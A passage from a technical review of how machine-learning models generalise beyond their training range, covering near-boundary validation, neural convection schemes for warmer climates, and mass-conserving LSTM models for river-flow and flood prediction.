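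Incomplete knowledge did more damage, as the four-input experiment mentioned earlier showed. These are its full results, with raw values for the inputs that lack the correct features:

| Inputs with the correct features | OOD error |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.353 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.503 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.599 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.535 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.009 |

Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the product in the label, which ties all four inputs together. An error in one sine carries over to the whole product, which explains why three correct inputs are not enough. It explains less well why three are worse than none, and testing a label without the product would help to settle this. Always predicting the average label would have given an error of 0.246, lower than that of any of the first four models, so partial knowledge produced nothing usable here.

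Partial knowledge can help. In the planet data, linear regression on $\log a$ and raw $M$ had an OOD error of 14.1%, compared with 63.1% when both inputs were raw. With raw $a$ and $\log M$, the error exceeded 9,999%. Orbit size varies much more than stellar mass between the training and test planets, which may explain why the correct form matters more for orbit size.

Even complete and correct features need enough data. For a label that is the product of all the sines, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, $d$. With $M^d$ samples, $M=4$ gave an OOD $R^2$ of only 0.66 for four inputs (256 samples) and 0.70 for six (4,096 samples). $M=5$ raised it to 0.99 in both cases, using 625 and 15,625 samples. For labels that combined fewer of the inputs at a time, $M=4$ was usually enough. In all these runs the in-distribution $R^2$ was almost identical to the OOD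 $R^2$. With the correct features, the remaining error therefore came from having too few samples rather than from the shift, and in-distribution error was again a reliable measure of OOD error.

### Choosing features with data from beyond the boundary

If several feature sets fit the training range, the natural way to choose between them is to train a model with each, score the models on labelled data from just beyond that range, and keep the set that scores best. Aguilar and colleagues call this near-boundary validation.

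One test of near-boundary validation used a sine wave with noise of 0.01. The training data were 200 points between $-\pi$ and 0, the validation data were 100 points between 0 and $\pi$, and the final test data covered $\pi$ to $3\pi$. The candidate features for linear regression were sine and cosine, polynomials of degree 7 or 9, and raw $x$. Near-boundary validation selected sine and cosine in all 300 trials. Five-fold cross-validation on the training data selected them in 244 trials (81.3%) and one of the polynomials in the other 56. A degree-7 polynomial can match half a sine wave to within about 0.00001, far less than the noise, so scores from inside the training range can hardly distinguish it from the sine.

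The comparison favours near-boundary validation, which had 100 extra labelled points from the region where the candidates diverge. Such data are unavailable in many applications, and anyone who has them could also train on them. The result suggests that a few labels from outside the training range help more in choosing features than many more from inside it. Holding back the outer edge of the training range, as suggested earlier, avoids the need for outside labels but leaves a narrower range to train on.

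The validation strip in this test was also as wide as the training range. With 100 validation points and the same noise, narrower strips gave these results:

| Width of strip, as a share of the training range | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 72% |
| 2.5% | 78% |
| 5.1% | 90% |
| 10.2% | 97% |
| 40.7% | 100% |

Strips narrower than about 5% did worse than cross-validation. The reason is the same as in Proposition 1. For two known candidates and $n_V$ points in the strip, the best possible rule is right with probability

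$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n_V}\,\Delta_V}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta_V$ is the root-mean-square difference between the candidates at those points. A wider strip increases $\Delta_V$, and more points or less noise can partly make up for a narrow one. Across 144 combinations of width, sample size and noise, near-boundary validation beat cross-validation in all 71 cases where $\sqrt{n_V}\,\Delta_V/\sigma$ was at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73.

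The right features must also be among the candidates. If they are missing, the method will still select a candidate, which may fit the strip well but fail further out.

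## Atmospheric convection in a warmer climate: rescaled inputs against conservation laws

In the sine, planet and reaction tasks, the correct law fits on one line. Storms heat and moisten the air around them in ways that no such formula describes, but physicists do know some of the rules storms obey. Climate researchers have built two of these rules into neural networks: the conservation of energy and water, and the way the humidity of the air changes with temperature.

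### The task

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells that are typically tens of kilometres wide. The air motions that form clouds are between about 100 m and 10 km across, so the model can't directly simulate convection, the rising of warm, moist air. Instead, it estimates the effect of convection with a scheme called a parameterisation. Finer models can simulate storms explicitly, but running them for a century takes too much computation. Researchers therefore run one for a year or two and train a neural network to reproduce its results from coarse-grid data alone.

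In the main experiments below, the network receives 64 numbers that describe one column of air: the temperature and specific humidity (the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air) at 30 heights, the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight, and two flows of heat from the surface. One of these flows, the latent heat flux, is the energy that evaporated water carries upwards. The network predicts the rates of moistening, total heating, infrared heating and solar heating at each height, 120 numbers in all. Researchers convert these rates to watts per square metre, so the mean squared errors below are in W²/m⁴.

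The usual test uses a simulated planet covered by ocean, where the experimenter sets the surface temperatures. Raising them all by 4 °C gives a warmer climate with known correct answers. The tropics of the warmer planet are hotter than anything in the training data, while its middle latitudes resemble the tropics of the original climate.

An early test suggested that conserving energy is not enough for a model to generalise to a warmer climate. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of similar training examples, so its predictions conserve energy if every example does. The forest simulated the training climate accurately but failed in the tropics of a warmer one, starting at roughly the latitude where the warm climate became hotter, on average, than the hottest part of the training climate.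 A forest trained only on the warm climate worked in both, because the higher latitudes of the warm climate supplied examples for the tropics of the cooler one.

### Two ways to impose conservation

Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, imposed four laws on each column, covering energy, water, infrared radiation and solar radiation. All four are linear. The water law, for example, is

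$$E=\sum_k m_k\dot q_k+P,$$

where $E$ is evaporation from the surface, $m_k$ is the mass of air in layer $k$ per unit area, $\dot q_k$ is the rate at which convection adds water to that layer in any form, and $P$ is precipitation.

The soft version adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal P+(1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE}.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ measures how far the four budgets are from balancing, MSE is the mean squared error, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The hard version changes the architecture instead. Its network has 218 outputs, because the budgets involve more quantities than the heating and moistening rates. The network predicts 214 of them, and fixed final layers calculate the other four by subtraction. For example, once the network has predicted all but one of the terms in the water budget, the last term is whatever makes the budget balance. The training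 loss covers all 218 outputs, so the network learns with the subtraction in place.

The networks trained on three months of simulated data, with these results:

| Model | Error, training climate | Error, 4 °C warmer | Budget violation, 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 747 | 265 |
| Unconstrained network | 156 | 633 | about 300,000 |
| Penalty, $\alpha=0.01$ | 154 | 471 | about 2,000 |
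| Penalty, $\alpha=0.5$ | 177 | 496 | 470 |
| Hard constraint | 169 | 567 | about 0 |

Every constrained network had a lower error than the unconstrained one in the warmer climate, and Beucler and colleagues concluded that the constraints helped the networks generalise. But the network that conserved energy and water exactly improved least, whereas one would expect it to improve most if conservation were the reason for the gain. A small penalty may instead have helped as a general restraint on the network. The spreads given with these averages describe variation between samples, not between repeated training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

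Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-Consistent, Data-Driven Models of Convection*, trained networks on 42 million samples from a full year and looked at the warm tropics separately. The unconstrained, penalised and hard-constrained networks all failed there, with errors as large as a fivefold overestimate of moistening.

The two findings are compatible because the 2019 errors are averages over the whole planet, and much of the warmer planet is still within the training range. Even the best network's error tripled on the warmer planet, from 154 to 471. The constraints may have reduced the networks' average error somewhat, but they did not make the networks usable in regions where they had to extrapolate.

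### Why a balanced budget can hide large errors

Suppose an atmosphere has two layers, and convection heats the upper one by 100 W/m² and the lower one by 50 W/m². A network that predicts 500 and −350 satisfies the energy law exactly, because the total is still 150, but its prediction for each layer is wrong by 400 W/m².

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, give the general form. Let $e_k$ be the error in output $k$ and $c_k$ its coefficient in one of the laws. Since the true values satisfy the law, a prediction that also satisfies it must have $\sum_k c_ke_k=0$. Squaring this gives

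$$\sum_k c_k^2e_k^2=-\sum_k\sum_{l\neq k}c_kc_l\,e_ke_l.$$

The left side can be arbitrarily large as long as errors of opposite sign cancel. In the two-layer example, both sides equal 320,000.

Four conservation laws also constrain 218 outputs very little. They force the errors to cancel in four combinations of outputs and leave the other 214 directions free. If errors were spread evenly over all directions, removing the part that breaks the laws would reduce the mean squared error by less than 2%.

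The experiments in the 2021 paper fit this account. Imposing the conservation laws made the sum of the heating and moistening terms in the energy budget more accurate, but not the individual terms. In the training climate, the network with the hard constraint came within 3% of the most accurate unconstrained one. The paper states that obeying the laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training set.

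The laws are still worth imposing to limit drift in long simulations. As the 2019 paper explains, realistic climate change is a response to an energy imbalance of only about 1 W/m², so a network that creates or destroys that much energy can swamp the effect under study. However, the laws give the network no information about how storms behave in hotter air.

### Rescaling humidity, temperature and evaporation

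The second approach changes the inputs so that the warm climate looks more like the training climate. Beucler and colleagues tried this in 2020 with relative humidity and rescaled outputs, and both changes improved the predictions. The fullest test, *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* by Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021; published version 2024), transforms three inputs.

Specific humidity needs it most. Air can hold only a limited amount of vapour before water condenses, and the pressure of vapour at this limit, $e_{\text{sat}}$, follows the Clausius-Clapeyron equation:

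$$\frac{d\ln e_{\text{sat}}}{dT}=\frac{L_v}{R_vT^2},$$

where $T$ is temperature in kelvins, $L_v\approx2.5\times10^6$ J/kg is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, and $R_v\approx461$ J/(kg K) is the gas constant of water vapour. Near 300 K, the right side is about 0.06, so the limit rises by about 6% per degree. Over 8 degrees it rises by about 60%. Air that stays at 70% of its limit therefore contains about 60% more vapour in the warmer climate, which can put its specific humidity far outside the training range.

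Relative humidity divides the specific humidity $q$ by its value at the limit:

$$\text{RH}\approx\frac{q}{q_{\text{sat}}(T,p)},\qquad q_{\text{sat}}=\frac{R_d}{R_v}\,\frac{e_{\text{sat}}(T)}{p},$$

where $p$ is air pressure and $R_d$ is the gas constant of dry air. It is still 70% after the warming. The equation guarantees only that relative humidity has nearly the same upper bound in every climate. That its whole distribution changes little is a separate regularity, which climate scientists have relied on since the 1960s.

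For temperature, Beucler and colleagues substitute the buoyancy of an imaginary parcel of air that rises from near the surface without mixing. The parcel conserves its moist static energy,

$$h=L_vq+c_pT+gz,$$

where $c_p$ is the specific heat of air and $z$ is height. Its buoyancy is proportional to how much warmer it is than its surroundings. If the parcel is saturated and the temperature difference is small, linearising the Clausius-Clapeyron equation gives

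$$B=g\,\frac{h_{\text{parcel}}-h_{\text{sat}}}{\kappa\,c_pT},\qquad \kappa=1+\frac{L_v^2q_{\text{sat}}}{R_vc_pT^2},$$

where $h_{\text{sat}}$ is the energy that the surrounding air would have if it were saturated. Warming raises both energies, so their difference changes less than the temperature does. Buoyancy is also closer to what drives a storm.

The third transformation divides the latent heat flux by $L_v(q_{\text{sat}}-q)$, a measure of how dry the air is near the surface. Over water, evaporation is roughly proportional to this dryness times the wind speed and air density. The division removes the factor that grows quickly with warming and leaves mainly the effect of wind speed.

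### Do the rescaled inputs vary less?

The table shows the Hellinger distance, as a percentage of its maximum, between each input's distribution in a cold climate and in one 8 °C warmer. The last column comes from a second climate model, which includes continents.

| Input | Ocean planet | Planet with continents |
|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity, about 4 km up | 35.1 | 29.5 |
| Saturation deficit ($q_{\text{sat}}-q$), same height | 36.5 | 31.0 |
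| Relative humidity, same height | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Temperature, about 1.5 km up | 64.3 | 37.3 |
| Temperature relative to the surface air, same height | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Buoyancy, same height | 14.7 | 7.6 |
| Temperature, about 14 km up | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Buoyancy, same height | 42.2 | 20.9 |
| Latent heat flux | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Latent heat flux divided by specific humidity | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Latent heat flux divided by saturation deficit | 9.9 | 14.0 |

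An input based on the right physical law can still shift in distribution as the climate warms. The saturation deficit comes from the same equation as relative humidity, but its distribution shifts as much as that of raw specific humidity, because the deficit also grows with warming.

The input with the smallest distance was not the best one either. Temperature relative to the surface air shifted less than buoyancy at 1.5 km, yet networks that used this temperature input generalised markedly worse in the middle latitudes. Dividing the latent heat flux by specific humidity gave a slightly smaller distance than dividing it by the deficit, but a larger error in new climates. Each distance also measures the shift in only one input, so the distances cannot show whether combinations of inputs have shifted.

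Beucler and colleagues therefore chose between candidates by training on the cold climate and measuring the error in a climate 4 °C warmer. They reserved a third climate, another 4 °C warmer, for the final test. This is a form of near-boundary validation, so they used labelled data from a warmer climate to choose the inputs.

### Results when the climate warms

The raw and rescaled networks had the same architecture, number of parameters (122,872) and training data, so the raw network is a good unconstrained control. After training on the cold ocean planet, they did about equally well on validation data from that climate, with errors of 172 for the raw network and 169 for the rescaled one. On the planet 8 °C warmer, the raw network's error rose to 2,167 and the rescaled network's to 422.

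A warm climate is also harder to predict because its storms are more vigorous. Even a raw network trained directly on the warm planet had an error of 362 there. The rescaled network's error of 422 was only about 17% higher, so most of its increase from 169 would have occurred without any failure to generalise.

Linear regression on raw inputs was much less accurate than the raw network in the training climate, but almost three times as accurate in the warm climate, where its error was 759. The rescaled network beat both baselines, which is stronger evidence than beating only the raw network. Rescaling helped linear regression much less, reducing its error from 759 to 671.

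Beucler and colleagues also added the transformations one at a time. In the warm tropics, replacing specific humidity with relative humidity reduced the error by a factor of 5 to 10. Adding buoyancy reduced it further, and so did adding the rescaled latent heat flux for every output except solar heating. In early trials, transforming temperature alone appeared to do harm, and its benefit emerged only when humidity was transformed too. Partial correction also did harm in Aguilar and colleagues' task with four periodic inputs.

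Buoyancy may explain part of the improvement because it already contains the link between the surface and the air above it, which the network then does not have to learn from the data. SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, suggested that the rescaled network relied mostly on inputs from near the height it was predicting. But the network's derivatives showed strong effects from distant heights, so this explanation is less certain than the improvement itself.

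Networks with rescaled inputs were still more accurate in about 95% of comparisons even when both kinds of network were trained on the cold and warm planets. The transformations therefore make learning easier as well as reducing the shift.

One limitation is that the formula for $q_{\text{sat}}$ matches the one in the simulations' cloud physics. This probably matters little for relative humidity, because the saturation curve of water is well established. But the tests can't show how well the approach would work on real storms, which may differ from simulated ones in other ways.

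### Results when the planet gains continents

Beucler and colleagues also tested networks on a planet with continents. The next table gives the errors for six shifts. "Regularised" networks use two techniques that involve no knowledge of the atmosphere. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and batch normalisation rescales its internal values.

| Training planet → test planet | Linear regression, raw | Network, raw | Network, raw, regularised | Network, rescaled | Network, rescaled, regularised |
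|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean → warm ocean | 759 | 2,167 | 3,225 | 422 | 483 |
| Warm ocean → cold ocean | 328 | 386 | 248 | 199 | 210 |
| Cold continents → warm continents | 508 | 709 | 512 | 292 | 346 |
| Cold ocean → cold continents | 242 | 1,098 | 258 | 297 | 224 |
| Warm ocean → warm continents | 507 | 1,354 | 728 | 1,241 | 567 |
| Cold continents → cold ocean | 299 | 247 | 247 | 312 | 229 |

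The rescaled network without regularisation is the most accurate in each of the first three rows, where only the temperature changes. One of these rows is for the planet with continents, so the method can handle warming even when there is land.

The results differ in the last three rows. When a network trained on the cold ocean planet was tested on the cold planet with continents, rescaling reduced its error from 1,098 to 297, but plain linear regression achieved 242 and regularisation without any physics achieved 258. On the warm planets, rescaling made little difference, and in the reverse direction, from continents to ocean, it increased the error from 247 to 312. Combining rescaling with regularisation gave the lowest error in two of these three rows, but its error on the cold planet with continents was still well above the 116 of a raw network trained there.

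The transformation of the latent heat flux is part of the problem because it assumes that the surface always has water to evaporate. Over dry ground, very little water may evaporate even when the air is far from saturated, so dividing the flux by the deficit no longer gives a measure of the wind. In the model with continents, this transformation made the distribution shift slightly more with warming, as the distances above show.

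The shift to the planet with continents is also of a different kind, because it introduces land, seasons and a different pattern of sea temperatures, and the two simulations use different versions of the climate model. The transformations correct for the effect of temperature on moisture. That knowledge is still true, but much of it is not relevant to these changes.

### Learning the aligned features instead

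Finding good transformations took expertise and trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) instead learns them with a network. This is domain adaptation, as defined earlier, because the method needs inputs from the warm climate but no labels, so it doesn't require knowing how convection behaves there.

CERA first passes the temperature and water content at each height through an encoder, which produces three features. A decoder must reconstruct the original inputs from all three, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. Two of the features must have similar distributions in both climates, and only these go to the network that predicts convection. The third can hold whatever differs between climates. Training minimises

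$$(1-\lambda_p-\lambda_E)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\lambda_p\,\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda_E\,\text{EMD}(Z_0,Z_{+4}).$$

The prediction loss uses labels from the cooler climate only. EMD is the earth mover's distance between the aligned features in the two climates. If the weight $\lambda_E$ is too large, the features shrink towards constants. After some initial tests of generalisation, Liu and O'Gorman chose the largest weight that avoided this.

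The table gives $R^2$ averaged over five types of output. Liu and O'Gorman trained every model with five seeds.

| Model | Training climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

These results confirm, in a different set-up, that the hand-made features help in a warmer climate and do not reduce performance in the training climate. CERA did better still. A version of CERA without the alignment term also beat the raw network with every seed, but by less than the full method and with more variation between seeds. Both the alignment and the encoder therefore contributed to the gain.

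CERA's lead over the hand-made features depends on what the networks predict. When Liu and O'Gorman retrained the networks to predict the combined heating and moistening rates that Beucler and colleagues had used, CERA and the hand-made features were about equally accurate in the warm climate. Results with the hand-made features also varied least between random seeds.

All three networks still made errors in predicting rainfall in the warm tropics. The raw network greatly overestimated extreme rain, while the network with hand-made features underestimated both average and extreme rain. CERA came closest, but it produced too little rain between 40 and 300 mm per day and lost accuracy in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere.

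CERA reduces the need for expert features, but it needs a description of the future climate, which has to come from a climate model or an estimate. Establishing its success also required labels from the warm climate, because aligned features can still fail, as in the example by Zhao and colleagues.

### Tests inside a running climate model

All the errors so far come from offline tests, in which the network receives a correct description of the atmosphere each time. In a coupled test, the network's predictions change the simulated atmosphere, which then supplies the network's next inputs. Small errors can therefore accumulate or push the simulation into conditions absent from the training data.

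Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, ran such a test in ARP-GEM, a French global atmosphere model. Their networks replaced only the model's deep convection scheme and learned from that scheme's outputs instead of from a storm-resolving simulation. One version received a measure of total humidity and the other relative humidity. Both trained on the present climate and ran for five years with the sea surface 4 °C warmer. Each version's error is the difference between its average maps and the original model's.

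| Input | Rainfall error (mm per day) | Error in outgoing infrared radiation (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Total humidity | 0.976 | 4.98 |
| Relative humidity | 0.845 | 3.72 |

Using relative humidity as an input reduced the rainfall error by 13% and the infrared error by 25%. It had made no difference in offline tests on the present climate, so the benefit appears to be specific to warming. But it made the map of solar radiation at the top of the atmosphere less accurate, possibly because the simulated clouds contained too much liquid water.

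These gains are much smaller than the offline gains on the ocean planet. Coupling may not be the reason, because this test also had less warming, replaced less of the model's physics and left temperature untransformed. Both simulations remained stable for all five years. Networks also transferred better from the warmer climate to the present one than in the other direction, as O'Gorman and Dwyer had found with random forests.

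Conservation laws and other physical constraints may matter more for keeping a coupled model stable. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a decade-long simulation in ICON, another climate model, with a learned scheme for the formation of cloud droplets, ice and rain. They report that physical constraints and repeated testing in the coupled model were key to stability, and that good offline accuracy was not sufficient. The scheme has not yet reduced ICON's average errors, so the study is stronger evidence for stability than for accuracy.

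In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested an energy constraint in an emulator, a network that replaces the whole atmosphere model. Earlier versions had trained on data in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together. When the researchers warmed the sea by 4 °C without changing carbon dioxide, one earlier version predicted that the land would cool. It could not have learned the separate effects of two inputs that always changed together.

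Clark and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a constraint that closes the global energy budget after each six-hour step by adding the same amount to the temperature everywhere. The second was new training data in which carbon dioxide varied independently of sea temperature. They trained emulators with neither remedy, with each one alone, and with both, using 90 simulated years of data and two seeds in every case.

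In the test with a warmer sea, the energy constraint made no robust difference, and the varied data mattered most for accuracy. The main emulator, which used both, predicted the pattern of warming to within 0.22 °C. Without the varied data, the constraint helped somewhat when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, by slowing an unrealistically fast response, but it did not produce the correct one. With the varied data, the emulator approximately conserved energy even without the constraint. Data that separate two correlated inputs can show which one caused a change, which an energy budget cannot do. The varied data also included seas several degrees warmer than today's, so the emulator trained on them did not have to extrapolate as far as the convection networks did.

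In the same experiments, enforcing a conservation law turned an error in atmospheric moisture into an error in rainfall. After carbon dioxide quadrupled, an earlier emulator let the amount of water in the air rise much too quickly. Evaporation had not increased enough to supply the extra water, so a correction that enforces the water budget reduced rainfall to make up the difference. Global rainfall fell by almost 1 mm per day, about ten times as much as in the physical model.

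## Rainfall and river flow: a network that must conserve water

River forecasting allows conservation laws to be tested on real measurements, a test the convection networks did not have. A basin, or catchment, is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Rain and melted snow leave it through the river, through evaporation and plants, or by sinking into deep groundwater. Hydrologists predict the river's flow from the weather, usually starting from the rule that the change in stored water equals what comes in minus what goes out. They divide the flow by the basin's area so that rain and flow are both in millimetres per day.

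### How the network predicts streamflow

The standard deep-learning model for this task is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads the weather one day at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called cell states, as its memory. To predict one day's flow, it typically reads 365 days of precipitation, temperature, sunlight and humidity, along with fixed properties of the basin such as its soil and vegetation. On day $t$ the memory changes to

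$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old value stays. The new information is $g_t$, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters. An output gate then selects what to read from the memory, and a final layer turns the result into a flow.

The memory can carry the effect of January's snow through to April. But the cell states have no units, and nothing stops the network from predicting more river flow than there was rain.

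Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cell states into amounts of water. Their mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM) separates precipitation $x_t$ from the other inputs, which only control the gates. Each day it computes

$$m_t=R_tc_{t-1}+i_tx_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot m_t,\qquad c_t=(1-o_t)\odot m_t.$$

The entries of $i_t$ are positive and sum to 1, so they split the rain among the cells without losing any. Each column of the matrix $R_t$ also sums to 1, so it moves water between cells without changing the total. A fraction $o_t$ of the water in each cell then leaves, and the rest stays. The predicted flow is the sum of the outflows $h_t$, excluding that of one "trash cell", which stands for evaporation and other unmeasured losses.

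Suppose 1 mm of rain falls on an empty basin with two cells. Cell 1 feeds the river and cell 2 is the trash cell. The input gate is $(0.8, 0.2)$, and half the water in each cell leaves every day. The second day is dry, and $R_t$ moves a quarter of the water in cell 1 to cell 2.

| Step | Cell 1, river (mm) | Cell 2, trash (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, after the rain | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Leaves on day 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
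| Stays overnight | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Day 2, after the transfer | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Leaves on day 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Stays overnight | 0.15 | 0.10 |

After two days, 0.55 mm has reached the river, 0.20 mm has left through the trash cell and 0.25 mm is still in storage, which adds up to 1 mm. Hoedt and colleagues prove that water is conserved in this way for any weights and any number of days.

The trash cell can take any share of the rain, however, so conservation only sets an upper limit on the river's flow. The total predicted flow cannot exceed the recorded precipitation plus the water in storage at the start.

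When conservation does determine the answer, the constraint can help a great deal out of distribution. In another test by Hoedt and colleagues, networks learned to add two marked numbers from a list of 100, all between 0 and 0.5. The mean squared error was 0.004 for the MC-LSTM and 0.008 for the LSTM. When the numbers ranged up to 5, the error rose to 0.8 for the MC-LSTM and 21.4 for the LSTM.

The constrained network had no such lead in predicting river flow. Hydrologists score predictions by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is the $R^2$ between predicted and observed flow. Across 447 basins in the United States, the median NSE was 0.744 for the MC-LSTM, 0.763 for the LSTM and 0.676 for the best conventional model. Both networks underestimated the highest 2% of flows, the MC-LSTM by 14.7% and the LSTM by 15.7%. Hoedt and colleagues called the MC-LSTM the state of the art for flood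 prediction based on that difference of one percentage point. But their test did not separate floods that resembled the training data from floods that did not.

### Floods larger than any in a basin's training record

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, made that separation in 498 basins. They fitted a probability distribution to each basin's recorded yearly flood peaks to estimate its five-year flood, the peak that the river has a 20% chance of exceeding in any one year. They trained the models only on years whose peak was no larger than this, and tested them on years between 1996 and 2014 with larger peaks. Because the networks take a year of past weather as input, they also kept at least one year between training and test years.

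The researchers compared the two networks with two conventional models. The Sacramento model, which they calibrated separately for each basin, moves water between a few soil stores. The US National Water Model simulates the land surface and river channels in more detail. Its developers had included floods in the calibration data, which gave it a slight advantage. The August 2021 preprint by Frame and colleagues gives these medians. "Ordinary split" means training on 1981 to 1995 and testing on 1996 to 2014.

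| Model | NSE, ordinary split | NSE, unseen floods | Bias in highest 2% of flows, ordinary split | Bias in highest 2% of flows, unseen floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| MC-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento | 0.63 | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

NSE tends to be higher in wet years because the flow varies more, so the useful comparison is between models within a column. Requiring the network to conserve water made almost no difference to NSE in the ordinary split but lowered it by 0.04 in the flood years. The constrained network still had a higher NSE than both conventional models.

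Frame and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an LSTM can discard the excess water from an unfamiliar storm, while an MC-LSTM has to store or release it. They argue that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it adds value only if it helps training find a better one. That is a fair description of a network with plenty of relevant data. But when several functions fit the training data equally well, as in the sine experiments of Aguilar and colleagues, shrinking the set can itself improve out-of-distribution generalisation.

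The test may also have required less extrapolation than it appears. Each test flood was larger than anything in its own basin's training record, but both networks trained on all the basins together, and a flood in a dry basin can resemble an ordinary year in a wet one.

The LSTM and MC-LSTM also differ in more than the conservation constraint. The MC-LSTM had 64 cells, which earlier work had found to suit it better, while the LSTM had 128. The MC-LSTM's gates receive each cell's share of the stored water instead of the total amount, so the network has only indirect information about how wet the ground is. This matters because wet ground sheds more of a new storm's rain than dry ground does.

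Hoedt and colleagues made a closer comparison in five basins by breaking conservation in one part of the MC-LSTM at a time. Accuracy fell in each case, most when the transfers between cells no longer conserved water. The test covered few basins and no unseen floods, but it suggests that features of the architecture other than conservation may explain some of the lost skill.

### When the measured rain is wrong

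Building a true law into a model can also make its predictions worse if the measurements are inconsistent with that law. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls on a basin and 70 mm reaches the river, but the gauges record only 60 mm of rain. A network that conserves the recorded rain can predict at most 60 mm of flow, plus any water already in storage. An LSTM, which does not have this constraint, can learn that the basin's flow exceeds its recorded rain.

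The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that such errors might explain why deep learning beats conventional models, all of which conserve water. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), tested this in 530 basins with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet records more rain than NLDAS over much of the eastern United States. The Sacramento model predicted far too much flow there with Daymet, so Daymet is probably the biased dataset.

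The table adds a second score, mutual information, which measures how much a prediction narrows down the observed flow and does not penalise a consistent bias.

| Score | Rainfall data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median NSE | Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Median NSE | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information, all basins | Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information, all basins | NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

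Frame and colleagues conclude that exact conservation explains only a small fraction of the gap between the Sacramento model and the LSTM. The MC-LSTM also conserves water exactly, but with Daymet its NSE was only 0.01 below the LSTM's, while the Sacramento model's was 0.12 below. With NLDAS, the MC-LSTM's NSE was no lower than the LSTM's. Their mutual information scores give conservation a larger share of the gap, about 40% with either dataset, although rounding makes that figure approximate. Even this is an upper limit on the effect of conservation, since the MC-LSTM and LSTM differ in other ways.

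The results for individual basins give some support to Beven's idea. They were scored by the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines the correlation between predicted and observed flow with errors in the average and variability of the predicted flow. With Daymet, the LSTM had the higher KGE in 323 basins and the MC-LSTM in 208. With NLDAS, the MC-LSTM led by 282 to 249. Conservation therefore did more harm with Daymet, the dataset that appears to be biased.

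Both networks nevertheless had a higher NSE with Daymet than with NLDAS, so they could learn to correct for Daymet's bias towards too much rain. A dataset that recorded too little rain would be a harder test for an MC-LSTM, because the trash cell can remove surplus water but no cell can supply missing water.

Measurement error does not readily explain the result on unseen floods, because that experiment used NLDAS, and with NLDAS enforcing conservation did not reduce accuracy in ordinary years. Rainfall errors could be worse in extreme storms, but the two datasets were compared over the 1990s as a whole, not separately for such storms.

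### From the driest years to the wettest

A 2024 preprint, *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, reports a benefit under what looks like a similar shift. The networks trained on a basin's driest years and predicted its wettest ones, and the constraint improved these predictions in 318 basins (67% of those tested). With only three years of training data, the constraint also made results more stable across random initial parameters in 450 basins (85%).

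The important difference is that each of these networks trained on a single basin. A network trained only on dry years from one basin has no data from wetter basins, so a constraint on where water can go may make up for some of the missing data. In the flood experiment, the other 497 basins could supply much of that information, leaving less for the constraint to add.

An anonymous referee of the preprint objected that LSTMs need many basins to work well, and that the MC-LSTM may have performed better only because the LSTM was poorly trained. This is a good reason not to expect the same benefit in a national model, but it matters less to someone who has only one short record. The share of basins where predictions improved also does not show how large the improvements were.

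The explanation is plausible but needs a direct test, because the two studies also differed in the scores they used and in how they chose the unfamiliar years. Repeating the flood experiment with both kinds of training, on the same basins and years, would show whether pooling the data removes the benefit.

### River flow in a warmer climate

Predictions for a warmer future climate cannot yet be checked against measured flows. *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2022) reports that an LSTM trained on 15 basins sometimes predicted more annual flow after substantial warming. With rainfall unchanged, warming should normally reduce flow by increasing evaporation. Training on more than 500 basins gave more realistic results.

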